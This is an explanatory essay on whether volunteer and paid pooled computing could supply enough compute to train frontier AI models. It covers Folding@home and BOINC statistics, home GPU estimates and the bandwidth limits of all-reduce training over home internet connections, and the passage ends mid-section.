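# Pooled and volunteer computing as a source of large-scale AI compute, and its effect on when transformative AI arrives

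## What pooling computers means, and why AI training is a hard case for it

Pooled computing uses machines belonging to many owners to work on one large problem. Anderson (2004), in *Going public*, traced the practice to two projects of the mid-1990s: GIMPS, a search for large prime numbers, and Distributed.net, which cracked cryptographic codes. Both sent pieces of their work to ordinary people's computers. SETI@home, which Anderson led, followed in 1999 with a search of radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. For a time in 2020, Folding@home, which simulates the movements of proteins, had more computing power than the world's leading supercomputers.

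Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, and few organisations can pay for that. Meanwhile, millions of capable machines sit idle for much of the day. According to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), academics, start-ups and some large corporations have all proposed systems that would pool such machines to train a model no single owner could afford. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) ask whether thousands of consumer devices could train one of the largest models over the internet. Their partial answer comes from a public run in which 330 contributors' nodes (a node is one participant's unit of hardware), most of them consumer graphics cards, took 40 days to train a language model of 8.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

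### Three arrangements

The term "decentralized training" covers arrangements that differ in who owns the machines, what connects them and why the owners take part.

In volunteer computing, members of the public lend their own machines to a shared project, usually unpaid. These are home computers on home internet connections, and the project has no authority over their owners. Anderson's *BOINC*, a 2004 paper on the software that most volunteer projects now use, contrasts this with grid computing, in which several institutions join their computers so that they act as one resource. *The Anatomy of the Grid* defines the aim of a grid as "flexible, secure, coordinated resource sharing" among individuals and institutions. Grid machines have professional staff and fast links between them, and an institution can dismiss an employee who falsifies results.

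Paid pooling draws on privately owned servers whose owners expect a return. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that produced a language model with 72 billion parameters. A system on the Bittensor blockchain scored and rewarded each participant's contributions. The run was permissionless, meaning that anyone who met the technical requirements could join without individual approval. But the organisers expected each participant to provide at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which means a data-centre server and rules out nearly every household.

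In multi-site training, one company trains a model across several of its own data centres, linked by dedicated fibre. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, sketched a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. The company would have enough machines and money, but it would spread the run out because no one place can easily supply so much electricity.

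*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into "community-driven" and "organizational" decentralization, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) divides it in much the same way. The first category sensibly groups volunteers with paid contributors, since both depend on the public internet, and "pooled training" is a convenient name for what they do when they train one model together. But the category also includes both gaming computers and eight-chip servers, which can hold models far too big for a gaming computer. Real runs also don't always separate donated computing from business involvement. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, relied on donated computing, and the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) credits companies as well as individuals for it.

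### How SETI@home divided its work

SETI@home is a good example of what volunteers' machines do well. Most of its data came from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, and a program at Berkeley cut the recordings into pieces called work units. *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program split the recorded band, 2.5 megahertz wide, into 256 strips, and that each work unit held 107 seconds of one strip. Consecutive units overlapped by about 20 seconds so that a signal lasting about 13 seconds, typically the longest, always fell whole inside at least one of them.

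A volunteer's computer downloaded a unit, roughly half a megabyte of samples, and searched it for steady tones, pulses and repeated waveforms, allowing for as many as 123,000 rates of drift in frequency. It then sent back a short list of anything unusual. The job typically took more than two hours on a Windows machine's CPU. The analysis of one unit didn't depend on any other, so volunteers could process them in any order and at any time.

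In 2005 the project moved to BOINC, the Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing, a platform that serves many scientific projects. Anderson (2019) describes how it works. The server sends each job to two unrelated computers. If their outputs agree, the project accepts them; if not, the server sends out a third copy, and so on until enough results match. The outputs don't have to match exactly, because different processors round numbers differently. SETI@home, for example, required frequencies to match within a tenth of a hertz. Running every job twice wastes half the computing, so the server tracks which machines are reliable and checks those only occasionally. When a machine misses its deadline, which may be weeks after it receives the job, the server gives the job to another machine. The volunteers' machines exchange data only with servers, never with one another.

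That design explains why, in Anderson's account, volunteer computing works for large streams of jobs where the number finished per day matters more than when any particular one comes back. It works poorly where machines must move a lot of data for each calculation.

Within those limits the totals were impressive. The usual unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations done per second. SETI@home used roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP over its lifetime, by Korpela and colleagues' estimate, and worked at something approaching 10^15 FLOP/s in its last years. AI chips have changed what that rate means. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and analysts express mixed stocks of hardware as a number of H100-equivalents. On that scale the 140,000 computers active in SETI@home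 in 2020 came to about one chip. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the volunteers, whose figure is for work done, while the chip's is a maximum.)

### One step of training

Like those jobs, training a neural network involves a lot of arithmetic on a lot of data, but it differs in the information a machine needs before it can start.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many chips, breaks a training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples, and a formula measures their error. The backward pass computes the gradient, which is a measure of how much a slight change in each weight would change the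 error. An update then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the next step starts from the new weights.

A model with a single weight w shows how each training step depends on the one before. Suppose the model predicts y as w × x, starts at w = 1, and has two training examples. The right answer is 3 for x = 1 and 4 for x = 2. If the error is (wx − y)², the gradient for one example is 2x(wx − y). The two gradients are −4 and −8, which average −6. Subtracting a tenth of that average from w gives w = 1.6. In the second step, the gradients are −2.8 and −3.2, which average −3, so w becomes 1.9. A second machine could not have computed the −3 ahead of time, because it depends on the 1.6 from the first step.

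Real training runs repeat this many thousands of times. Hugging Face puts the usual batch for recent language models at 4 million to 60 million tokens. With batches of 4 million, training on 1 trillion tokens takes 250,000 steps. A BOINC server can dispatch hundreds of jobs per second, so it could hand out 250,000 work units within an hour. It could not hand out the training steps this way, because each step has to wait for the one before it to finish.

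### Sharing the work inside a step

Engineers can still divide the work within each step in several ways, and Avraham and colleagues judge that two of these can be made to work over the internet.

The simpler method is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and takes its own share of the batch. In the one-weight model, machine A takes the first example and gets a gradient of −4, and machine B takes the second and gets −8. They exchange these gradients, average them to −6, and both move to w = 1.6, as a single machine would have done. If they skipped the exchange, A would move to 1.4 and B to 1.8, and they would then be training two different models. The textbook chapter *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from How To Scale Your Model, notes that the forward pass needs no communication; the machines combine their gradients once in each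 step.

That one exchange is large because a gradient contains a number for every weight. A model with 10 billion weights, at 16 bits each, has a 20-gigabyte gradient to exchange at every step. By comparison, a SETI@home volunteer's computer downloaded half a megabyte and then worked on it for hours.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers among machines. The output of each layer is the input of the next. Suppose a model has 40 layers and four machines take ten each. The first machine runs some examples through layers 1 to 10 and passes the intermediate results to the second, which continues with layers 11 to 20, and so on until the fourth machine computes the error. Gradients then travel back along the chain. The machines process the batch in small portions so that three of them don't sit idle while one works. The first machine starts on a new portion as soon as it has passed on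 the previous one.

A pipeline suits a pool of small machines because each machine needs memory only for its own layers. With data parallelism alone, every machine must hold the weights, gradients and optimiser state for the whole model. By Hugging Face's figures, these take up about 16 bytes per parameter during training, so a model of 10 billion parameters needs 160 gigabytes before it has processed any text, twice what an H100 holds. But a pipeline also requires data to cross the network repeatedly within a single step.

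Either way, the machines constantly depend on one another. As Avraham and colleagues explain, a step in ordinary training cannot finish until every participant has finished, so one slow or broken chip holds up the rest. This causes problems even in a well-run data centre. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Volunteers are much less dependable. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues experimented with several hundred of them and concluded in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (2021) that at least one participant would have network trouble in most training steps.

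Volunteers have trained neural networks in the SETI@home manner through MLC@Home, which Diskin and colleagues count among the few successes. The project trained many small, unrelated models, so each model could be a separate job, and a lost job could be restarted on another computer. The training of a single large model can't be split into independent jobs like this.

### How much computing a model takes

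The amount of arithmetic in a training run follows, to a good approximation, from two numbers:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Farhadi and Pratt (2026) teach the rule in a University of Washington course. The 6 comes from counting the operations per weight for each token. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass takes twice as many operations, 4, because each layer must compute one gradient for its weights and another to pass to the layer before. The count ignores the operations that relate tokens to one another, which are a comparatively small share of the work in large models.

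For a model of 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the rule gives

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

These are the dimensions of INTELLECT-1. SETI@home did about ten times as much arithmetic, but over two decades. One H100 running at its full rated speed would need 6 × 10^7 seconds, almost two years, to train the model. In practice no chip sustains its rated speed, and "utilisation" can mean the fraction of that speed that goes into useful training work. At a utilisation of one half, the figure How To Scale Your Model uses in an example, a hundred H100s would finish in two weeks. To do so, they would have to complete one of the 250,000 steps about every five seconds, including all communication. Larger models need much more computation. Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times as much as INTELLECT-1.

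Forecasters care about these quantities because more compute has tended to produce better models. The speaker in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture says that language models predict the next word more accurately when they are trained with more compute. Some forecasters of transformative AI, meaning AI that affects society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution, therefore estimate how much compute is needed to train such a system and then when anyone will have that much. Pooling would change the date if it put enough compute behind one model sooner than a company could. It would have to compete with frontier runs, the largest training runs of their time, which have recently grown about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

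## How much computing power there is to pool

The world contains far more hardware than any pooled project has gathered. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the global stock of AI chips came to about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, counting Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The largest data centres, such as Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, each held about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A project that pooled 2% of the global stock's computing power would therefore match one of these sites.

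Epoch AI thinks that a significant fraction of these chips could be idle for long periods. But most belong to companies that bought them to use or rent out, and a company with idle chips can look for a paying customer before it considers lending them. Epoch AI accepts that a pooled project would reach only a share of the stock, and that estimating this share is complicated. The best guide to it is how much computing power earlier projects attracted.

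### Folding@home up to 2020

Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing project so far. It began in 2000, when simulating the folding of even a small protein could take thousands of years on one computer. Researchers found ways to divide such a problem into shorter simulations that could run independently (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*). Each of these simulations, called a work unit, takes a volunteer's machine between tens of minutes and a few days.

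The shorter simulations run independently, but someone has to choose where each one starts. In their study of the coronavirus, Zimmerman and colleagues did this in rounds. They ran a batch of simulations, sorted the shapes the protein had taken into a map, and started the next batch from the most promising shapes. For the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, they ran these rounds on Microsoft's cloud, 22 simulations at a time. They then sent volunteers a varied set of starting shapes, which each volunteer's machine could simulate without waiting for another.

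In September 2007, Folding@home became the first computing system to sustain 10^15 FLOP/s, with a large contribution from volunteers' PlayStation 3 consoles. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 0.28 × 10^15 FLOP/s. By late 2019, the project's statistics page showed about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

When the pandemic began, Folding@home started studying the proteins of the new coronavirus. Zimmerman and colleagues report that it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months, partly because people who felt helpless wanted to do something useful. The total on its statistics page passed 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 25 March 2020. By 13 April it was about 2.4 × 10^18, and the project announced in a tweet that it was now faster than the top 500 supercomputers combined (reproduced in Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer*,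 2020). The peak is usually given as 2.43 × 10^18.

### What the peak figure measures

Folding@home publishes two totals for the computing power of the same machines. The native count is the number of operations the graphics cards perform. The "x86-equivalent" count estimates how many operations an ordinary x86 PC processor would need for the same calculation. According to Folding@home's *FLOPS* FAQ, an addition or a multiplication counts as one operation in both totals. A square root or an exponential is also one native operation, but a square root counts as 15 x86 operations and an exponential as 20, because graphics cards are much more efficient at such functions.

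If 5 of every 100 operations are exponentials, the native count is 100 and the x86 count, which treats each exponential as 20 operations, is 95 + 5 × 20 = 195. The real ratio is also close to two. AnandTech's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020) printed statistics for 25 March showing that Windows machines supplied 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s by the native count and 1.38 × 10^18 by the x86 count.

The peak of 2.43 × 10^18 is an x86 figure. It is fair for protein simulation because it reflects how many ordinary processors would have done the same work. It is the wrong figure for AI training, which consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions and gains nothing from fast exponentials. The native equivalent is about 1.2 × 10^18.

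Both totals are also estimates, made by multiplying the number of devices of each type by an assumed speed. AnandTech noted that the statistics page counted every processor that had returned a work unit in the previous 50 days, so the total could include machines that had stopped contributing weeks earlier. In *Over 2 exaflops!*, an April 2020 thread on the project's forum, a volunteer with one PC reported being listed as 13 active clients, apparently because the software registered again at every restart. It isn't clear whether such duplicates inflated the speed as well as the number of clients. Another participant said the servers were handing out no more than 130,000 work units an hour, which had not been enough to keep even 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s busy. If so, many of the machines in the total were idle.

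For a stricter estimate in their paper, Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices that took part within a three-day window, which at the peak meant about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores. The total was 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP/s, five times the peak speed of Summit, then the fastest supercomputer, and more than the top 100 supercomputers combined. This is again an x86 figure. Using the native speed they assume for each card, the total is about 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Graphics cards account for most of the total by either count, and the processor cores add little.

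One assumption may have made their estimate too low. They assumed 1.7 × 10^12 native FLOP/s per card, but a GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, can reach 5 × 10^12. If the average card was that fast, the pool's rated speed was about three times what they reported.

These details change what the surge would have been worth as a training run. Epoch AI multiplies 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s by 100 days and gets about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar in scale to the runs that produced GPT-4 and Llama 3. That seems too generous to me­chanical counting of this kind. Using native operations and the three-day window gives

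5.3 × 10^17 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Allowing for faster cards would triple this estimate, but assuming one-third utilisation would cancel the increase. The result is about three quarters of the computing used to train Llama 3 70B. Even this figure assumes that the volunteers' cards could have worked together on one model, though a GTX 980 has only 4 GB of memory.

At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, Folding@home's peak equalled about 2,400 H100s by the x86 count or 1,200 by the native count, compared with 300,000 at one of today's largest sites. This comparison understates the peak for Folding@home's own work, because the H100's rating is for 16-bit arithmetic. Most protein simulation on graphics cards uses 32-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is roughly fifteen times slower, so for that work the peak equalled up to 18,000 H100s. But AI training uses 16-bit arithmetic, and few cards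 from 2020 speed up nearly as much as an H100 does when they switch from 32-bit to 16-bit.

### How many volunteers remained

The surge didn't last. Later in the same forum thread, a participant noticed that the total had dropped to 2.19 × 10^18 and guessed that people were switching off machines because of the heat. In *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a thread from March 2025, a long-standing member blamed electricity costs, saying that volunteers joined enthusiastically in the first month of the pandemic and left when the power bill came. Both explanations are impressions, since nobody in either thread had surveyed the people who left.

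At the end of October 2025, Folding@home's total was 2.48 × 10^16 FLOP/s by the x86 count and 1.29 × 10^16 by the native count. That is 1% of the peak and well below the level of late 2019, before the pandemic, though the cause of the fall is less clear than its size. By the native count, the total equals about 13 H100s, fewer than two eight-chip servers contain.

The number of people has also fallen. A participant in the 2025 thread said the average since the pandemic has mostly been 8,000 to 12,000 active users, counting anyone who completes one work unit a week as active. LAR.SYSTEMS's *We Are Everything Folding@Home*, an independent tracker, showed 9,361 active contributors in April 2026.

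BOINC, the platform that SETI@home moved to, has lost computers more slowly, and its total speed has risen. Guinness World Records' *Largest computing grid* lists it with about 527,880 active computers and an average of 5.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in August 2010. In August 2026 it had 130,853 active computers, belonging to 25,314 people, and averaged 1.52 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The number of computers fell by three quarters, but the average computer was about eleven times as fast, so the total nearly tripled. Computers outside BOINC improved too, and its 2026 total, spread over more than two dozen projects, would rank about 139th among the world's supercomputers.

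Folding@home and BOINC together now supply a little under 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the rated speed of fewer than 30 H100s. Adjusting for the full fifteenfold difference between 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic would raise that to around 400 H100s. Either way, the computers now volunteered for science would not amount to a competitive training cluster, even if all of them switched to training AI.

### An estimate for home graphics cards

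Most people with a suitable computer have never joined such a project, however, and gaming hardware has improved a lot since 2020. An estimate of what homes could supply has to multiply six factors:

useful FLOP/s = graphics cards in use × share with enough memory × rated speed × share of the day available × share of owners who join × utilisation

Memory matters because each card has to hold its part of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 24 GB card could hold a full copy of a model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, with no room left for intermediate results. Cards with less memory can still hold a few layers of a larger model, but the less memory each has, the more cards it takes to hold one copy. A minimum of 24 GB is a reasonable threshold, and it excludes most gaming cards.

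Requiring a 24 GB card also excludes many keen volunteers. NumberFields@home's *Top computers* lists the machines that have recently contributed most to that BOINC project. In June 2026 the tenth on the list had two RTX 4070 Super cards with 12 GB each, and the eleventh had an RTX 4070 Ti Super with 16 GB. Two machines are too few to generalize from, but they show that people can rank near the top of a volunteer project without owning a 24 GB card.

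The table gives a low and a high case. The numbers of cards and the shares with 24 GB of memory are round assumptions, set far apart because small changes in them don't affect the conclusion. The speeds are roughly the 16-bit ratings of two 24 GB consumer cards, Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX 4090. Utilisation is again a share of rated speed.

| Factor | Low case | High case | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
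| Graphics cards in use | 100 million | 200 million | 2 |
| Share with at least 24 GB | 1% | 4% | 4 |
| Rated speed of each, FLOP/s | 7 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 2.3 |
| Hours available per day | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Share of owners who join | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Useful FLOP/s, averaged over the day | 4.7 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 7,300 |

Folding@home provides evidence on the share of owners who join. Its 9,361 active contributors in 2026 would be about 0.01% of 100 million card owners, which is the low case. The 280,000 cards that took part at the peak in 2020 would be between 0.14% and 0.28% of the totals in the table. The high case of 1% therefore assumes participation about four to seven times as high as during a global pandemic, sustained for the length of a training run.

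In the low case, a hundred people contribute suitable cards, which together do about half as much computing as one H100 could at its full rated speed. In the high case, 80,000 people contribute, and their cards average 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s over the day before allowing for utilisation, or 8,500 H100-equivalents. That is several times what Folding@home had at its peak, but less than 3% of the computing power of one of the largest data centres of December 2025.

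Participation accounts for a hundredfold difference between the two cases, while the next largest factor, memory, accounts for a fourfold one. Participation is also the hardest factor to predict. Folding@home's number of active devices rose more than thirtyfold in three months and then fell most of the way back, though the stock of hardware did not change enough to explain either movement.

The world's home PCs probably have more computing power in total than any leading AI company's cluster, but most of their graphics cards have too little memory to be suitable. If 100 million cards average 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, about the speed of a mid-range gaming card, they add up to 3 million H100-equivalents, ten times the largest clusters. Counting only the 24 GB cards, and assuming every owner takes part around the clock, the total is 70,000 H100-equivalents in the low case and 1.3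 million in the high case. In the low case, the suitable cards therefore have less computing power than the largest clusters even with full participation. In the high case, they have more only if about a third of all owners lend their cards for 16 hours a day.

Folding@home had 280,000 graphics cards at its peak. If a project attracted that many, and every one was an RTX 4090 running day and night, their combined rated speed would be 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is equivalent to 45,000 H100s, or 15% of a single site with 300,000 H100s. A real surge would supply less, because it would bring a mixture of older cards, available for only part of the day.

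### What payment has mobilised

If participation is the main constraint, paying people might ease it. Bitcoin is the largest network that anyone can join with their own hardware for a reward. Its participants, called miners, each guess a number, combine it with a batch of transactions, and run both through a fixed scrambling function, called a hash, until one of them gets a particular kind of result. No method works better than guessing, and the first miner to succeed earns new bitcoins and transaction fees, so miners who make more guesses per second earn more on average.

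Epoch AI values the equipment behind this at about $30 billion. The estimate starts from figures that IREN, a mining company, gave its investors in November 2024. Capacity for 10^18 hashes per second cost IREN about $30 million:

- The mining machines cost $18.90 for each 10^12 hashes per second, or $18.9 million in all.
- They draw 15 megawatts, and the sites and electrical equipment to supply that cost $750,000 per megawatt, or about $11.3 million.

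The whole network was running at about 943 times that capacity, so rebuilding it at one company's prices would cost about $28 billion. Miners may have actually spent quite a different amount. If every miner's equipment were as efficient as IREN's, the network would be drawing about 14 gigawatts, more than the 10-gigawatt multi-site run that Epoch AI sketched for a single AI company.

None of the mining machines could train a model, because their chips can only compute the hash function. An AI project might be able to use the sites and power connections, which make up a little over a third of the cost, but it would have to buy new chips. According to Epoch AI, $30 billion would pay for an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, capable of a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which was enough for a frontier run in December 2025. That is about 150 times the size of the training run Epoch AI estimates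 for Folding@home at its peak.

Bitcoin mining has two advantages that AI training lacks, so the Bitcoin figure should not be read as a forecast for AI. The system automatically issues new coins to whoever does the work, whereas somebody has to fund a training run or expect to earn money from the model. Miners' guesses are also completely independent of one another, so a miner in a remote place with cheap power and a mediocre internet connection loses very little by being far from the others.

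Bitcoin also shows that payment tends to attract large operators. A household with a gaming PC can't compete with IREN, a company that builds sites by the megawatt. Paid pooling of AI chips has so far also tended to attract people who own servers. The largest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 was Templar, which was then training the 72-billion-parameter Covenant model on eight-chip servers. It achieved an effective training speed of about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That exceeds the stricter native estimate for all of Folding@home in 2020, and Templar's machines were all working on a single model. Epoch AI put the effective speed of a frontier data centre at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, some 300 times Templar's, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation.

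## Why standard training stalls on internet connections

In ordinary data parallelism, every replica must combine its gradient with all the others before the next step begins. For a 10-billion-parameter model, this takes a second or two in a data centre and more than an hour on a typical home connection. With waits that long, a pool of thousands of home computers training this way could do less useful work than one data-centre chip.

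### Averaging gradients

Engineers call the operation that combines the gradients an all-reduce. Each machine starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the average of everyone's lists. The obvious method sends every list to one machine, which averages them and sends back the result. But with a thousand participants, at every step that machine must receive a thousand gradients and send out a thousand copies of the average.

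It is better to share out the averaging. Suppose four machines each divide their gradient into quarters, and each machine takes charge of one quarter. Every machine sends the other three the quarters that they are in charge of, which means sending three quarters of a gradient and receiving the same amount. It then averages the four versions of its own quarter and sends the result to the other three, which again means sending and receiving three quarters of a gradient. In total, each machine sends 1.5 gradients and receives 1.5. For R machines, the amount in each direction is

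2 × (1 − 1/R) × size of the gradient

With 100 machines this is 1.98 gradients, and it never exceeds two.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) proves that machines passing sums to one another can't do better. Suppose each of R machines holds one number. Adding up the numbers takes at least R − 1 messages, and when the last of these arrives, only its receiver can know the total. The other R − 1 machines each need at least one more message, which makes at least 2(R − 1) messages, or nearly two per machine. Network equipment that does the adding can roughly halve the load on the machines, but somebody then has to run equipment that handles every participant's gradient.

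### How fast the links are

Chips in a data centre use one kind of link within a server and another between servers. In an example configuration that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe, Nvidia's NVLink connects the eight chips in a server and gives each chip 2,400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) in each direction. Between servers, each chip has 200 Gbit/s.

Home connections are thousands of times slower. Upload speed is usually the bottleneck, because each machine in an all-reduce sends as much data as it receives, and most homes upload more slowly than they download. Worldwide median speeds on fixed lines in November 2025 were 56.95 megabits per second (Mbit/s) for uploads and 106.84 Mbit/s for downloads, according to Ookla Speedtest data in ISPreview's *2025 vs 2024* (2025). The median upload speed had risen by 13% in a year. In the United States, it reached 68.31 Mbit/s in early 2026, three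 times the level of early 2022, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a post on American home networks.

Upload speeds are rising much faster in some homes. Telecompaper's *Speedtest analysis highlights cable uplink progress in US and Canada* reports that the median upload speed rose almost elevenfold in two years, to 223.6 Mbit/s, in areas where the cable company Spectrum had upgraded most of its network. Areas with older equipment showed little improvement. All these figures come from people who chose to run a speed test, and the results depend heavily on which test they used. ISPreview reported that another service, SpeedOf.Me, measured a worldwide average upload speed of only 19.9 Mbit/s in the first half of 2026.

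The table shows how long many machines would take to average the gradient of a 10-billion-parameter model over each link. At 16 bits per number, the gradient is 20 gigabytes, so each machine has to send about 40 gigabytes.

| Link | Speed in each direction, or upload | Time per all-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in a server | 2,400 Gbit/s | 0.13 seconds |
| Between servers in a data centre | 200 Gbit/s | 1.6 seconds |
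| Upgraded US cable, median | 223.6 Mbit/s | 24 minutes |
| US fixed line, median | 68.31 Mbit/s | 78 minutes |
| World fixed line, median (Ookla) | 56.95 Mbit/s | 94 minutes |
| World average (SpeedOf.Me) | 19.9 Mbit/s | 4.5 hours |

### Five thousand years

Epoch AI worked through the case of a much larger model on a home connection that uploads at 60 Mbit/s. The example is based on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its training used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. With gradients at 32 bits per number, each update takes

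2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

and 235,000 updates take about 5,000 years. Sending 16-bit numbers would halve that. Recruiting more volunteers wouldn't reduce it at all, because the sum contains only the size of the gradient, the speed of the connection and the number of updates.

Epoch AI also worked backwards to find the largest model whose gradients could be averaged in ten minutes. The connection can send 3.6 × 10^10 bits in that time. Dividing by two for the all-reduce and by 32 bits per number gives a limit of about 600 million parameters.

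Pooling wouldn't be worthwhile for a model that small. A common rule, Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for this model. In batches of 4 million tokens that is 3,000 steps, and at ten minutes each the exchanges alone would take three weeks. The whole run needs only about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which one RTX 4090 gaming card could do in eight days at 40% of its rated speed.

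### When more machines stop helping

A machine doesn't have to sit idle for the whole exchange. The backward pass computes gradients for the last layer first, so the machine can send those while it works on earlier layers. If the overlap is perfect, a step takes as long as the computing or the transfer, whichever is longer. The machines therefore stay busy only if

computing time per step ≥ transfer time per step

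The computing time is 6 × parameters × tokens per batch, divided by the combined speed of the nodes. The transfer time is about 2 × parameters × bits per number, divided by the bandwidth of one node.

| Change, with all else fixed | Computing time per step | Transfer time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Model twice as large | doubles | doubles |
| Batch twice as large | doubles | unchanged |
| Every node twice as fast | halves | unchanged |
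| Twice as many nodes | halves | almost unchanged |
| Bandwidth twice as high | unchanged | halves |

Faster nodes and extra nodes both make the problem worse, since they finish their computing sooner and then wait. The number of parameters appears in both times, so it cancels out. Setting the two times equal gives the most computing that a pool can usefully do, however many machines join:

maximum useful FLOP/s = 3 × tokens per batch × bandwidth ÷ bits per number

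With 60 Mbit/s uploads, 16-bit numbers and a batch of 60 million tokens, which is at the top of the usual range, standard training could use at most 6.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is about two thirds of the rated speed of a single H100, and ten or eleven RTX 4090s would reach it. The optimistic estimate for home graphics cards, 3.4 × 10^18 useful FLOP/s, is 5,000 times this limit. In three months, a pool running at the limit would do about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train INTELLECT-1.

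The formula is slightly too lenient because it counts the forward pass, while the exchange can overlap only with the backward pass. How To Scale Your Model counts only the backward pass, so its condition is somewhat stricter. A Google TPU v5p chip needs about 850 tokens per step to stay busy when all its links carry gradients. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a batch of 16 million tokens could therefore be spread over some 18,800 chips, enough to train Llama 3 70B in about 17 days. An RTX 4090 on a 60 Mbit/s connection would need nearly 6 million tokens per step to stay busy.

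The maximum rises only in proportion to connection speed. At the 223.6 Mbit/s of upgraded American cable, it would be 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or two and a half H100s. Paid contributors can get faster connections by putting servers in data centres. If each had 10 Gbit/s, the maximum would be about 110 H100s, which is useful but far below what a frontier run uses.

Larger batches would help too, but with diminishing returns. A gradient computed from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the right change in each weight, and averaging over more examples reduces the noise. Past a point called the critical batch size, there is little noise left to remove. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a model in which a step at the critical size achieves half the improvement of a step with an infinitely large batch. Using ten times as many tokens raises that to 91%, so most of the extra computing is wasted. Batches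 also couldn't grow nearly enough to use the optimistic pool of home cards, because they would need 300 billion tokens each and would use up a training set of 15 trillion tokens in 50 steps.

In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis, a company that develops pooled training, argues that idle time matters less when the machines are donated. Long says that a volunteer's card may be doing other things anyway, and that the speed of the whole pool is what matters. This is a fair point about utilisation, but the maximum above limits the speed of the whole pool. Long accepts that standard methods slow down massively over the internet and wants to change them.

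The model's size cancels out only if the pool's speed stays the same. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model twice as large also needs twice as many tokens, and so four times as much computing. The pool must therefore be four times as fast to finish in the same time. Epoch AI assumes that the batch can grow as the 0.3 power of the number of training tokens, so doubling the tokens allows a batch 23% larger. The computing time per step then falls by almost 40%, while the transfer time doubles. Models that use only some of their weights for each token are even harder to train over the internet. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so it does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model the same size that uses all of them, but it has to exchange an equally large gradient.

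Simulations of training across data centres show the same trade-off. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), machines using ordinary data parallelism needed 100 Gbit/s to spend 95% of their time computing on a model of 1 billion parameters, 200 Gbit/s for 10 billion and 300 Gbit/s for 100 billion. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) varied the computing time per step for a model of 5 billion parameters split between two data centres. Reaching 95% took 198 Gbit/s when each step had one second of computing, and 40 Gbit/s, about a fifth as much, when it had five. One company can buy links of this speed between its own sites, so bandwidth is a much smaller obstacle to multi-site training than to volunteer training.

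### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however short it is. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) treats the time for an all-reduce as the sum of the two:

time = 2 × (1 − 1/R) × size of the gradient ÷ bandwidth + latency

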